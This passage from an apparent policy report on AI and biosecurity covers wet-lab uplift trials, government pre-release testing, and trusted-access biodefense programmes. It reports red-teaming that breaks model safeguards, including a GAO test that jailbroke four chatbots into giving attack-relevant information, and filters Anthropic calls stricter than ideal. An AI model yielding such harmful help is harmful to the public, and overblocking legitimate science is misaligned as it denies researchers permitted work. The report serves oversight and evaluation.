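The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a more worrying account. In internal studies, the Institute found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the report doesn't give the number of participants, their success rates or any results for people without a model. Some beginners at Active Site succeeded without AI, so the success of novices with a model doesn't establish uplift on its own.

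The link between use and success also does not show that the model was responsible, because determined people probably both ask more questions and work harder at the bench. Active Site looked for the same link in cell culture and found no significant one, but its estimate was too uncertain to rule one out. The UK AI Security Institute hopes to publish more of its laboratory results, and the most useful addition would be the numbers for a control group.

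The report's best-known figure on biology comes from a test of written protocols. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task than people with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check its scoring, which most paper trials don't do, but this doesn't show that the non-experts could have carried out the protocols themselves.

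No randomised laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to be public. OpenAI wrote in September that wet-lab studies might change its rating of GPT-6 Astra, so it may have some under way. No public laboratory trial seems to measure uplift for trained biologists either, although OpenAI had planned to include experts at Los Alamos. Trained biologists can ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes, so the results for beginners could be a poor guide to how much experts would gain.

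### Why good test scores did not carry over

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Active Site's trial, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The UK AI Security Institute found that by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on its questions about failed experiments. Yet participants in Active Site's trial got no clear benefit on the most important outcome.

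The usual explanation, that lab work depends on tacit knowledge a chatbot cannot supply, fits only some of the evidence. In its favour, both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because people learn physical techniques more easily by watching. But the results for individual tasks fit less well. Biologists had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most there. The models did worst at cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in analysing sequences and choosing materials.

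The trial is less reassuring if the main obstacle was wrong advice about sequences and materials, because a developer could fix that in the next model, whereas better models might not do much to make up for a lack of manual skill. The UK AI Security Institute also found that the models it tested up to October 2025 struggled to design DNA constructs from start to finish, so the weakness was probably real and not just a result of bad prompting. Researchers could check whether the models of late 2026 still have this weakness without running another trial.

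Another possibility is that beginners, unlike the specialists who write test questions, did not know how to get good answers. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. (This count excludes Claude, so the true share may be lower.) Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

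In cell culture, the heaviest users of the models did not do noticeably better, which suggests that poor use of the models does not fully explain the results. But the number of words someone exchanges with a model is a crude measure of skill, because a person who gets a clear answer at once uses fewer words than one who spends an afternoon disputing a wrong answer. A much better test would compare ordinary beginners with beginners who had several weeks of training in using models.

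Finally, part of the gap may come from how the trial defined success. Eight weeks was too short for most participants in either group to succeed. A model that gets people to the same point faster might produce many more successes in six months without producing more in two. The extra progress in the AI group fits this explanation, but the trial ended too soon to test it.

The trial also made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. Even a higher success rate would therefore not have shown that a beginner could build a dangerous virus alone.

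### Old models and new decisions

Laboratory trials take so long that their results describe models that developers have already replaced. The Los Alamos results for o1 appeared four months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Active Site's participants started in June 2025 and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of the trial. The results came out in February 2026. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the newest models in the trial were more than a year old.

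In a post for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Righetti writes that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so he accepts that they can't run a laboratory trial for each one. He proposes a separate series of trials, about one every six months, to check whether people are still interpreting the results of the faster written tests correctly.

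That would help, but less than it may seem. If each trial took almost eight months from first session to publication, as Active Site's did, the newest public results would describe models at least that old, and up to 14 months old just before the next trial came out. Trial teams could shorten the delay by giving developers and government institutes the main results privately as soon as they had them.

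Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than funding it, according to METR. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. Adding several hundred participants, which the power calculation suggests would be necessary, would presumably cost much more.

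Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large trials to find the moments when a model helps or misleads people, then turning those moments into tests that can run on every new model. Researchers could start with Active Site's records, putting the participants' cloning questions to a current model and counting how often it recommends the right materials. This would take days instead of months and show whether the mistakes that held people back in 2025 have disappeared. It would not show how a beginner would react to better answers.

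Righetti also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done this. His six-month schedule also requires that developers be able to tighten their safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. A company can do that for a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the evidence would have to come before the release.

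## Outside testing before a model is released

Outside testers do not have time to run a laboratory trial before a model is released, so they use written tests, computer tasks and red teaming. Most of their findings become public only if the developer publishes them.

### From an agreement to a release

CAISI tests models under memoranda of understanding with their developers. According to a March presentation by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the terms include special access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they try to break a model's safeguards, which could get an ordinary user's account closed. CAISI also has a memorandum with UK AISI and research agreements with groups such as SecureBio, RAND and METR, which can give it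 access to private tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the two older agreements continue under updated terms.

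Outsiders know little about the terms of the agreements beyond NIST's summary. The administration did not disclose their details or what controls it would impose if a model did badly, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three new agreements that same month, without explanation.

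Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers a model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. For biology, the reduced safeguards are probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, because refusals leave testers unsure what a model can do. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST doesn't say how many of them covered biology.

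CAISI then shares its results with the developer in confidence to help it improve its safeguards. It also aims to pass findings to national-security agencies. The public usually has to rely on the developer's system card, which can be brief about outside work. In the contents list of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the sections on expert red teaming, red teaming with CAISI and a set of automated biology tests all start on page 178, so the section on CAISI's biological testing is less than a page long.

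As the last step, the company itself decides whether and how to release the model. OpenAI says it may delay the launch of a model that reaches its High threshold, limit who can use it or turn off some features.

### What governments add

A company can hire biologists, but hiring them doesn't give it access to classified information about weapons programmes. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that a handful of companies have most of the technical expertise in advanced AI but lack expertise in national security (CNAS, 2025).

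The US government's main attempt to combine the two is a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which CAISI chairs. Its founding members in November 2024 were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The taskforce covers chemical and biological security, among other subjects. Its members are supposed to lend staff and facilities, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming.

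CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This should help especially with biology, because a specialist's questions can reveal which routes to a weapon the government worries about. In a classified environment, the specialist can ask those questions without showing them to everyone at the company who reads the logs.

How well the taskforce works today is less clear. NIST last updated its public description in May 2026, when the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The White House had removed CAISI's director the month before, four days after he started. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By October, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

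In November two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings, including those about bioweapons, to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could happen.

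The testing itself seems to have continued at least until July, when two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the center was still testing new models as before.

### Who tested and who decided

Outsiders did much of the work behind Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Contractors recruited participants for the planning trial, Deloitte graded the plans, and outside virologists had written the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic set the pass marks and drew the conclusion. It could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of uplift that its policy linked to stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), so it released the model with them. The trial was too imprecise to show whether Opus 4 gave that uplift, but it was just about good enough to support Anthropic's more modest conclusion.

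OpenAI seems to have largely made its decision about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, before it had the final model. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High capability level in biology. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models below that level, and a committee of its board had reviewed the plan. When it released ChatGPT agent in July, it rated the model High as a precaution.

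OpenAI had consulted outside experts on its threat model and tests, and was working with CAISI and UK AISI. But since it was going to treat the model as High anyway, outsiders could now help most by attacking the safeguards. OpenAI had teams of red teamers try to get past all of its defences together, as a determined and well-resourced attacker would. This kind of testing finds faults that a company can fix before launch, but it can't determine whether a model meets the High threshold.

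Anthropic's judgements about CB-2 in 2026 are a harder case. Independent evidence is worth more when a company decides that a danger has not arrived, because a mistake could leave people exposed, whereas wrongly assuming that the danger has arrived mostly loses the company some customers. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1, which covers known weapons, but not CB-2, which covers novel ones. It released the model as Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology, and as Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

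Outsiders had examined the equivalent question for some earlier models. The Opus 4.6 card and an earlier card both list biological red teaming with CAISI aimed at ASL-4, the next level up. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Transformer found that the system card lists several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The same was true of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. Vulnerabilities are useful evidence about the safeguards, but they don't help much in deciding whether the underlying model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, which is what CB-2 is about.

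In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it judged the model's chemical and biological risk to be no greater than Mythos 5's. It gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing models is reasonable and saves time, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5's risk, it could easily have misjudged Opus 5's in the same way.

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May, so Anthropic had apparently gone three months and several models without adding one. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and commission independent assessments of the risk. Independent assessments would change the most, because outsiders already supply some of the evidence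 but would then also have a say in the conclusion.

OpenAI divided the work on GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Outsiders supplied data and questions for the biology tests, and OpenAI turned the scores into a rating. The two pandemic experts who probed GPT-6.2 Astra were closer to independent testers.

Amazon's study with Nemesys Insights is one of the clearer examples of a contractor's test influencing a release. Four of the paper's authors are from Nemesys. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans, and Gupta and colleagues write that the findings informed Amazon's decisions about safeguards and deployment.

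Readers of system cards usually have less information. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that used the STREAM reporting standards and found that no model report met all of the criteria for chemical and biological tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, without testing the models.

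### Money, questions and time

Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so neither depends on a developer for its budget. But CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. Transformer reports that a loan from another government fund brings CAISI's total this year to about $15 million, and that UK AISI's budget is almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

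From its first agreements in August 2024 to May 2026, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month, or 24 a year. If it spent its whole regular budget on them, that would be

$10 million ÷ 24 ≈ $420,000 per evaluation

and the real figure must be lower, since CAISI has other work. That is about what the Virology Capabilities Test cost to create and less than a quarter of what Active Site spent on its trial. Other agencies lend staff and laboratories, which helps. Even so, CAISI couldn't pay for laboratory trials on more than a few models a year, even if it had time to run them.

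Publicly funded testers also depend on the government of the day, as CAISI's problems this year show. UK AISI has close political ties too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, such links give the institute influence. They could also expose it to pressure if a minister wanted a particular answer.

It is harder for a developer to prepare a model for a test, even by accident, when outside testers write their own questions. In October, for example, CAISSI and Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions on dual-use chemistry. Scale kept the questions private so that models would not have seen them in training, and ran the test on about 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They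 usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual-use. DualChem doesn't cover biology, but the same reason for keeping questions private applies to biology tests.

Keeping questions private is difficult when the tester has to send them to the developer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators refused to submit their private questions to Fable 5 because Anthropic stores everything users send to it for 30 days. Filters also screened each question for biology and other risky subjects. They either blocked a flagged question or sent it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an evaluator could end up testing a different model. Anthropic acknowledges that it made the filters stricter than ideal and says it plans to reduce false alarms. That is a fair choice for a public product, but it makes public access a poor substitute for an agreement with the developer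 when evaluating a model.

Even testers with good access have little time. Anthropic's own staff face this problem too, and the release conclusions in the Opus 4.6 card include a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". The amount of time outside testers get under CAISI's memoranda is not public, but an argument over a separate presidential order gives some idea of what developers will accept. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers volunteer up to 30 days' access before they give certain models to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

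Thirty days is enough for written tests, red teaming and perhaps a short planning trial. Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, plus time to analyse the results, so even the 90 days in the draft would have been tight for a similar trial.

### Publishing a result and stopping a release

In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. By the end of the month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had written to Cairncross and another official asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd was especially interested in CAISI's work on Chinese models. By November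 CAISI still hadn't resumed publishing, although Scale had been able to publish DualChem.

Developers and institutes have legitimate reasons for keeping some results private. A helpful-only model is dangerous if leaked or stolen, and each organisation given access adds to that risk. A full account of a successful biological red-teaming session would be an information hazard. Long reviews also delay products, including ones that help scientists. A tester who promises confidentiality will probably be shown more than one who insists on publishing everything.

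These are good arguments for withholding prompts, methods and the details of dangerous answers, but not for withholding how long the testers had or whether they agreed with the developer's rating.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has shown that a government body can safely publish a result of this kind. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT with scenarios about an explosive device and the electrical grid. Within 12 hours, they got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help with an attack. The public report, released in November, omits the prompts and methods and does not identify the platforms in its detailed findings, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

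The GAO also published the companies' comments on its work. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. The tests didn't cover biology, and they came after the models' release, when findings can only lead to repairs. But the GAO didn't have to negotiate access with the companies first, so it didn't depend on an invitation they could withdraw.

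Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and according to Transformer, nobody in the US government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A developer that takes a bad result seriously can still stop a release, but it decides for itself whether the result puts the model above one of its thresholds.

The US government has other ways to keep a model off the market. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and both went offline. It also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. A struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders seems to have mattered more.

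### Voluntary testing and the law

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 did little to strengthen that connection for biology. It set up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency identifies with a classified test of hacking ability. The order doesn't mention biology. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had to design the scheme, in consultation with the Commerce Department. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, which provide much of the TRAINS taskforce's biology expertise, have no named role. The scheme that the White House finalised by early August also tests for hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

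A specialised biology model without hacking ability would therefore fall outside the scheme. The gap is probably smaller for general models, since those best at hacking also tend to be among the best at biology. Government testers might be able to examine both abilities during the same 30 days, but the order doesn't require them to.

In September the president asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. His administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could give evaluators more time, because they might follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a few weeks before launch. The benefit for biology would depend largely on whether the evaluators included biologists and could publish their disagreements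 with the company.

CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from transparency. That seems likely, because a developer risks much more by inviting testers when a bad result could stop a launch than when it expects a good one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues that the public should not have to take AI safety on faith. The White House holds that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation, and the order rules out using its testing scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval.

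Compulsory testing for biology would also be hard to write into law, because a law that could block a release would need a pass mark. Neither OpenAI's High threshold nor Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 contains a number. If Congress set a pass mark today, it would probably have to rely on written tests, which the best models already pass and which don't reliably predict what a beginner can do in a laboratory. A duty to admit outside testers and publish their conclusions would be easier to write because it wouldn't need a pass mark.

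Some lawmakers are working on proposals closer to that. The AI Security and Innovation Act would make CAISI permanent in law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and require the largest developers to have a licensed outside auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reported in July that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. After the GAO's report in November, Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, called for AI safety legislation and said one of the committee's first hearings would examine the risks.

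## Giving defenders access to advanced models

Trusted access is the main way developers help people who prepare for outbreaks without weakening the safeguards for everyone else. According to NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), such schemes make misuse less likely and provide a basis for overseeing what approved users do.

### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI has published a detailed account of how it grants access to GPT-Rosalind, a version of its models for biology and drug development. The first customers, in April 2026, included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says eligible organisations anywhere could apply from 11 September, with published prices from 5 October.

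OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and small or medium-sized companies to apply for free model access for defensive projects. Applicants explain what they will build, why AI would help, what success would look like and how they will share the results. They also answer questions about biosecurity and who could access the model. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and doesn't give detailed feedback on those it rejects.

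According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI checks whether an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use, suitable governance and the ability to control access. Private applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening, which should catch some impostors. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, public-health preparedness and biodefense. Each approved institution then decides which of its employees need the model, trains them and guards against insider threats.

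In June, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also left out the filters that block dangerous answers in real time on its public models. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon.

GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific's test of hands-on knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had refused only 1.8%, so customers who upgrade get a more capable model that refuses these questions about five times as often.

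Astra's scores of 63% and 90% on this test left its real ability unclear. GPT-Rosalind-6 shares Astra's weights, so it should have the same knowledge, and it scored 78.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 85.0% with refusals counted as right. If OpenAI tested both models under similar conditions, Astra's real ability probably lies between those last two scores.

After granting access, OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work and for use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. It relies on automatic classifiers, warning signs from an account or organisation, information from the customer and sometimes specialist review. Knowing the approved purpose makes misuse easier to spot than it is among ordinary users, whose purposes OpenAI doesn't know. If a customer applied to model the spread of influenza, for example, a series of questions about growing viruses ought to stand out.

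Without real-time blocking, OpenAI may notice a dangerous exchange only after the user has the answer. OpenAI says its review depends on how the customer runs the model and what information OpenAI has. If a government laboratory keeps its data private, OpenAI could have little to examine, and the laboratory would then have to do most of the monitoring itself.

If something looks wrong, OpenAI can ask for an explanation, add monitoring, narrow the customer's access, demand security repairs or end access. A change in the project or in the group of users can also prompt a review. Ending access prevents further help but can't take back advice the model has already given.

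### The companies' programmes

OpenAI's May announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, describes work with three institutions, each at a different stage. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already combines AI, supercomputing and laboratory tests to design medical countermeasures (vaccines, treatments and diagnostics for biological threats). The director of its Bioresilience Incubator said his team was examining how OpenAI's tools could help scientists interpret data and pick stronger candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory "intends to integrate" GPT-Rosalind into a protein engineering system to screen altered enzymes faster.

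OpenAI was also extending access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine development. An Ebola outbreak was under way at the time. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within about 100 days after a new threat is identified. OpenAI did not describe a specific project CEPI would use the model for.

A month later OpenAI published its five-part action plan. The company promised to equip defenders through trusted access, speed up medical countermeasures, build earlier warning systems, strengthen diagnosis and response, and measure the results. OpenAI excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, from the approved uses. The plan also covers respiratory protection and cleaner indoor air, which get less attention than drug design but work before anyone has identified the pathogen.

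The plan has no budget, deadline or numerical target. In much of it, OpenAI asks governments to pay for places to validate results, support manufacturing and make procurement easier. That division of labour is reasonable, since a model can't manufacture a vaccine, but it means the plan could achieve little even if OpenAI does everything it promised.

Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), the July announcement with Isomorphic Labs, reports that the companies have more than 15 partnerships with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups, but does not name the partners.

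AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves algorithms, can make it cheaper to analyse data from metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind gives trusted researchers its latest systems for designing vaccines, and Isomorphic has set up a unit to apply its drug-design system during an outbreak. The companies are also adapting a watermark to mark biological sequences that AI has designed. The companies give no figures for the savings or for how much sooner an outbreak would be detected.

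Anthropic has been stricter with biologists. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, so most researchers in the field have to use the less capable Opus models. Academic and nonprofit laboratories can get discounted plans, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

Anthropic worked with the US government to set up a life-sciences access programme for its strongest models, and has enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program and describes it as invite-only. In September Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model for cybersecurity and life sciences, which vetted organisations can use through the company's verification programmes.

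IntuitionLabs also reports that an August update to Anthropic's filters cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. If the filters still catch dangerous requests, the update may have helped more scientists than the access programme has so far, because nobody had to apply.

Anthropic also has an arrangement with the US Energy Department, which runs Livermore and Los Alamos. Anthropic aims to give the department's researchers access to Claude and a team of engineers who can build tools for them. Like the access programme, the arrangement is for science in general. Anthropic's clearest commitment to biodefense came in Britain in October.

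### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the lab two initial tasks, detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of medical countermeasures. The partners have promised different things:

| Partner | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
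| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration; it "will look to provide" trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research (a British company) | Access to its biology models, and technical expertise |

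The government describes this as backing of up to £300 million. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is credits and model access, not cash. So the lab has £100 million for salaries, equipment and experiments, over a period the government has not stated.

The £200 million is hard to value because the companies supplying the credits also set the prices of their models. If serving £1 worth of answers cost a developer 40p (an invented figure), the full amount would cost the two companies £80 million. The credits are worth £200 million to the lab only if it would otherwise have bought that much. To use them all in five years, a staff of 100 would each have to use £400,000 of credits a year. That is possible if they run large numbers of AI agents or use OpenAI's computing credits for heavy calculations, but the lab could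 easily have more credits than it can use and too little money for bench work.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit. The government wants it to have enough autonomy to move as fast as a company, and hopes that philanthropists will add to its funds. A scientific advisory committee will draw members from universities, industry, charities and other nonprofits, and the government has promised further details about it. "Industry" could include OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would be better to decide whether it does before the lab chooses which models to build on.

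An advisory committee doesn't run an organisation, and the announcement does not specify who will appoint the lab's director or sit on its board, where it will be, when it will open or what it must publish. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* also noted that further details were still to come. No later news seems to have provided these details.

In November, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* put the wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative at £165 million. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reported matching amounts, with 100 million for the lab and a separate 65 million for countermeasures, but gave pounds as euros. The initiative brings together the lab, the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the government's defence laboratory. The lab will also help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed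 drugs.

Hindustan Times adds that the lab is meant to ensure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Neither of the lab's two initial tasks involves testing models for that risk. The UK AI Security Institute does that testing, and it received another £120 million. Keeping the two jobs separate makes sense because the lab will rely on gifts from companies whose models the institute has to judge.

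### What the programmes have achieved

The closest thing to a laboratory result comes from OpenAI's own *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, which reports tests with a partner called Onava. Proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding across five targets, and antibodies the model had redesigned still bound to their targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

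Binding matters because many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein. But a protein that binds may still fail to stop an infection, be unsafe, or be impossible to manufacture. The experiment therefore shows progress on an early step towards a countermeasure.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, and 63.2% against 55.8% on questions about real laboratory work. These small gains suggest that the specialised model's main benefit for approved users was fewer refusals. Infobae reports much larger gains for GPT-Rosalind-6, which scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, against 28.9% for version 5.5, and 37.7% against 16.7% in genomics.

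Those figures depend on the test settings. In June OpenAI had scored GPT-Rosalind-5.5 at 21.6% in genomics, so the company evidently changed the test or how it ran it. On the day GPT-Rosalind-6 came out, OpenAI also lowered Astra's published score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been able to search the web, unlike the models it was compared with. Higher scores are encouraging, but they don't show that people are better protected.

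The main claims stood as follows in November 2026:

| Programme | Claimed benefit | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Lawrence Livermore | Stronger candidates for countermeasures | Under way |
| OpenAI and Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Faster screening of enzymes | Announced |
| OpenAI and CEPI | Faster vaccine development | Announced |
| Google DeepMind | Cheaper detection of outbreaks | Under way |
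| Isomorphic Labs | Rapid drug design in an outbreak | Unit set up |
| Anthropic's access programme | Advanced biology help for vetted scientists | Under way, first participants enrolled |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Earlier detection, faster countermeasures | Announced |
| OpenAI and Onava | New proteins that bind to chosen targets | Measured in a laboratory, early step only |

None of these programmes appears to have published a validated countermeasure or a measured improvement in detection speed. Most are less than a year old and drug development takes years, so it is too early to call them failures or to cite them as evidence that AI has strengthened biodefense.

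### A fair measure of success

OpenAI's action plan proposes judging the company's work by outcomes such as earlier warning, faster scientific response and more effective countermeasures. These are the right outcomes, but each should be compared with what defenders could achieve without the model, as in an uplift trial.

To test early warning, a public-health agency could run the new system alongside its existing one on the same samples and record which raised an alarm first and by how many days. If cases double every four days, an agency that detects an outbreak eight days earlier can respond when there are a quarter as many cases. The agency would also have to count false alarms, because a system that raises one every week will usually be the first to flag a real outbreak, but officials will soon ignore it. Testing on past outbreaks would be quicker, but the results would be valid only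 if the model had not learned about those outbreaks in training.

For countermeasures, a laboratory could randomly assign some targets to teams with the model and others to teams without it. An independent laboratory would then test the teams' candidates, and the comparison would cover the whole time from receiving a pathogen's genetic sequence to having a working countermeasure.

The total time needed to produce a vaccine matters because AI may speed up only a small part of the process. Suppose a vaccine takes 300 days, with 20 spent on design and 280 on experiments, trials and manufacturing. A model that made design ten times faster would save 18 days, or 6% of the total. Its developer could accurately report a tenfold improvement even though the vaccine would still take 282 days, far longer than CEPI's goal of 100.

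Every project that applies to OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense has to define success in advance. OpenAI could easily start by publishing those definitions and reporting two years later how many projects had met them and how many had failed. Outsiders would learn much more from this than from the number of partners or the value of the credits.

### Help from the companies that raise the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to equip defenders against a danger that both say their models may increase. One objection is that this gives them credit for solving a problem they are making worse, and perhaps an excuse to release stronger models sooner. They are also close to the governments that accept their help. Reid quotes Matt Clifford praising the British lab on behalf of Anthropic. Clifford leads the company's international affairs and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

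Developers who add to a danger arguably ought to help pay for protection against it, as a chemical plant pays towards its own fire precautions. But the plant normally pays in money, not in its own products. A cash contribution would let the lab decide whether it most needed a model, a sequencing machine or five more virologists, while credits can be spent only on what the supplier sells.

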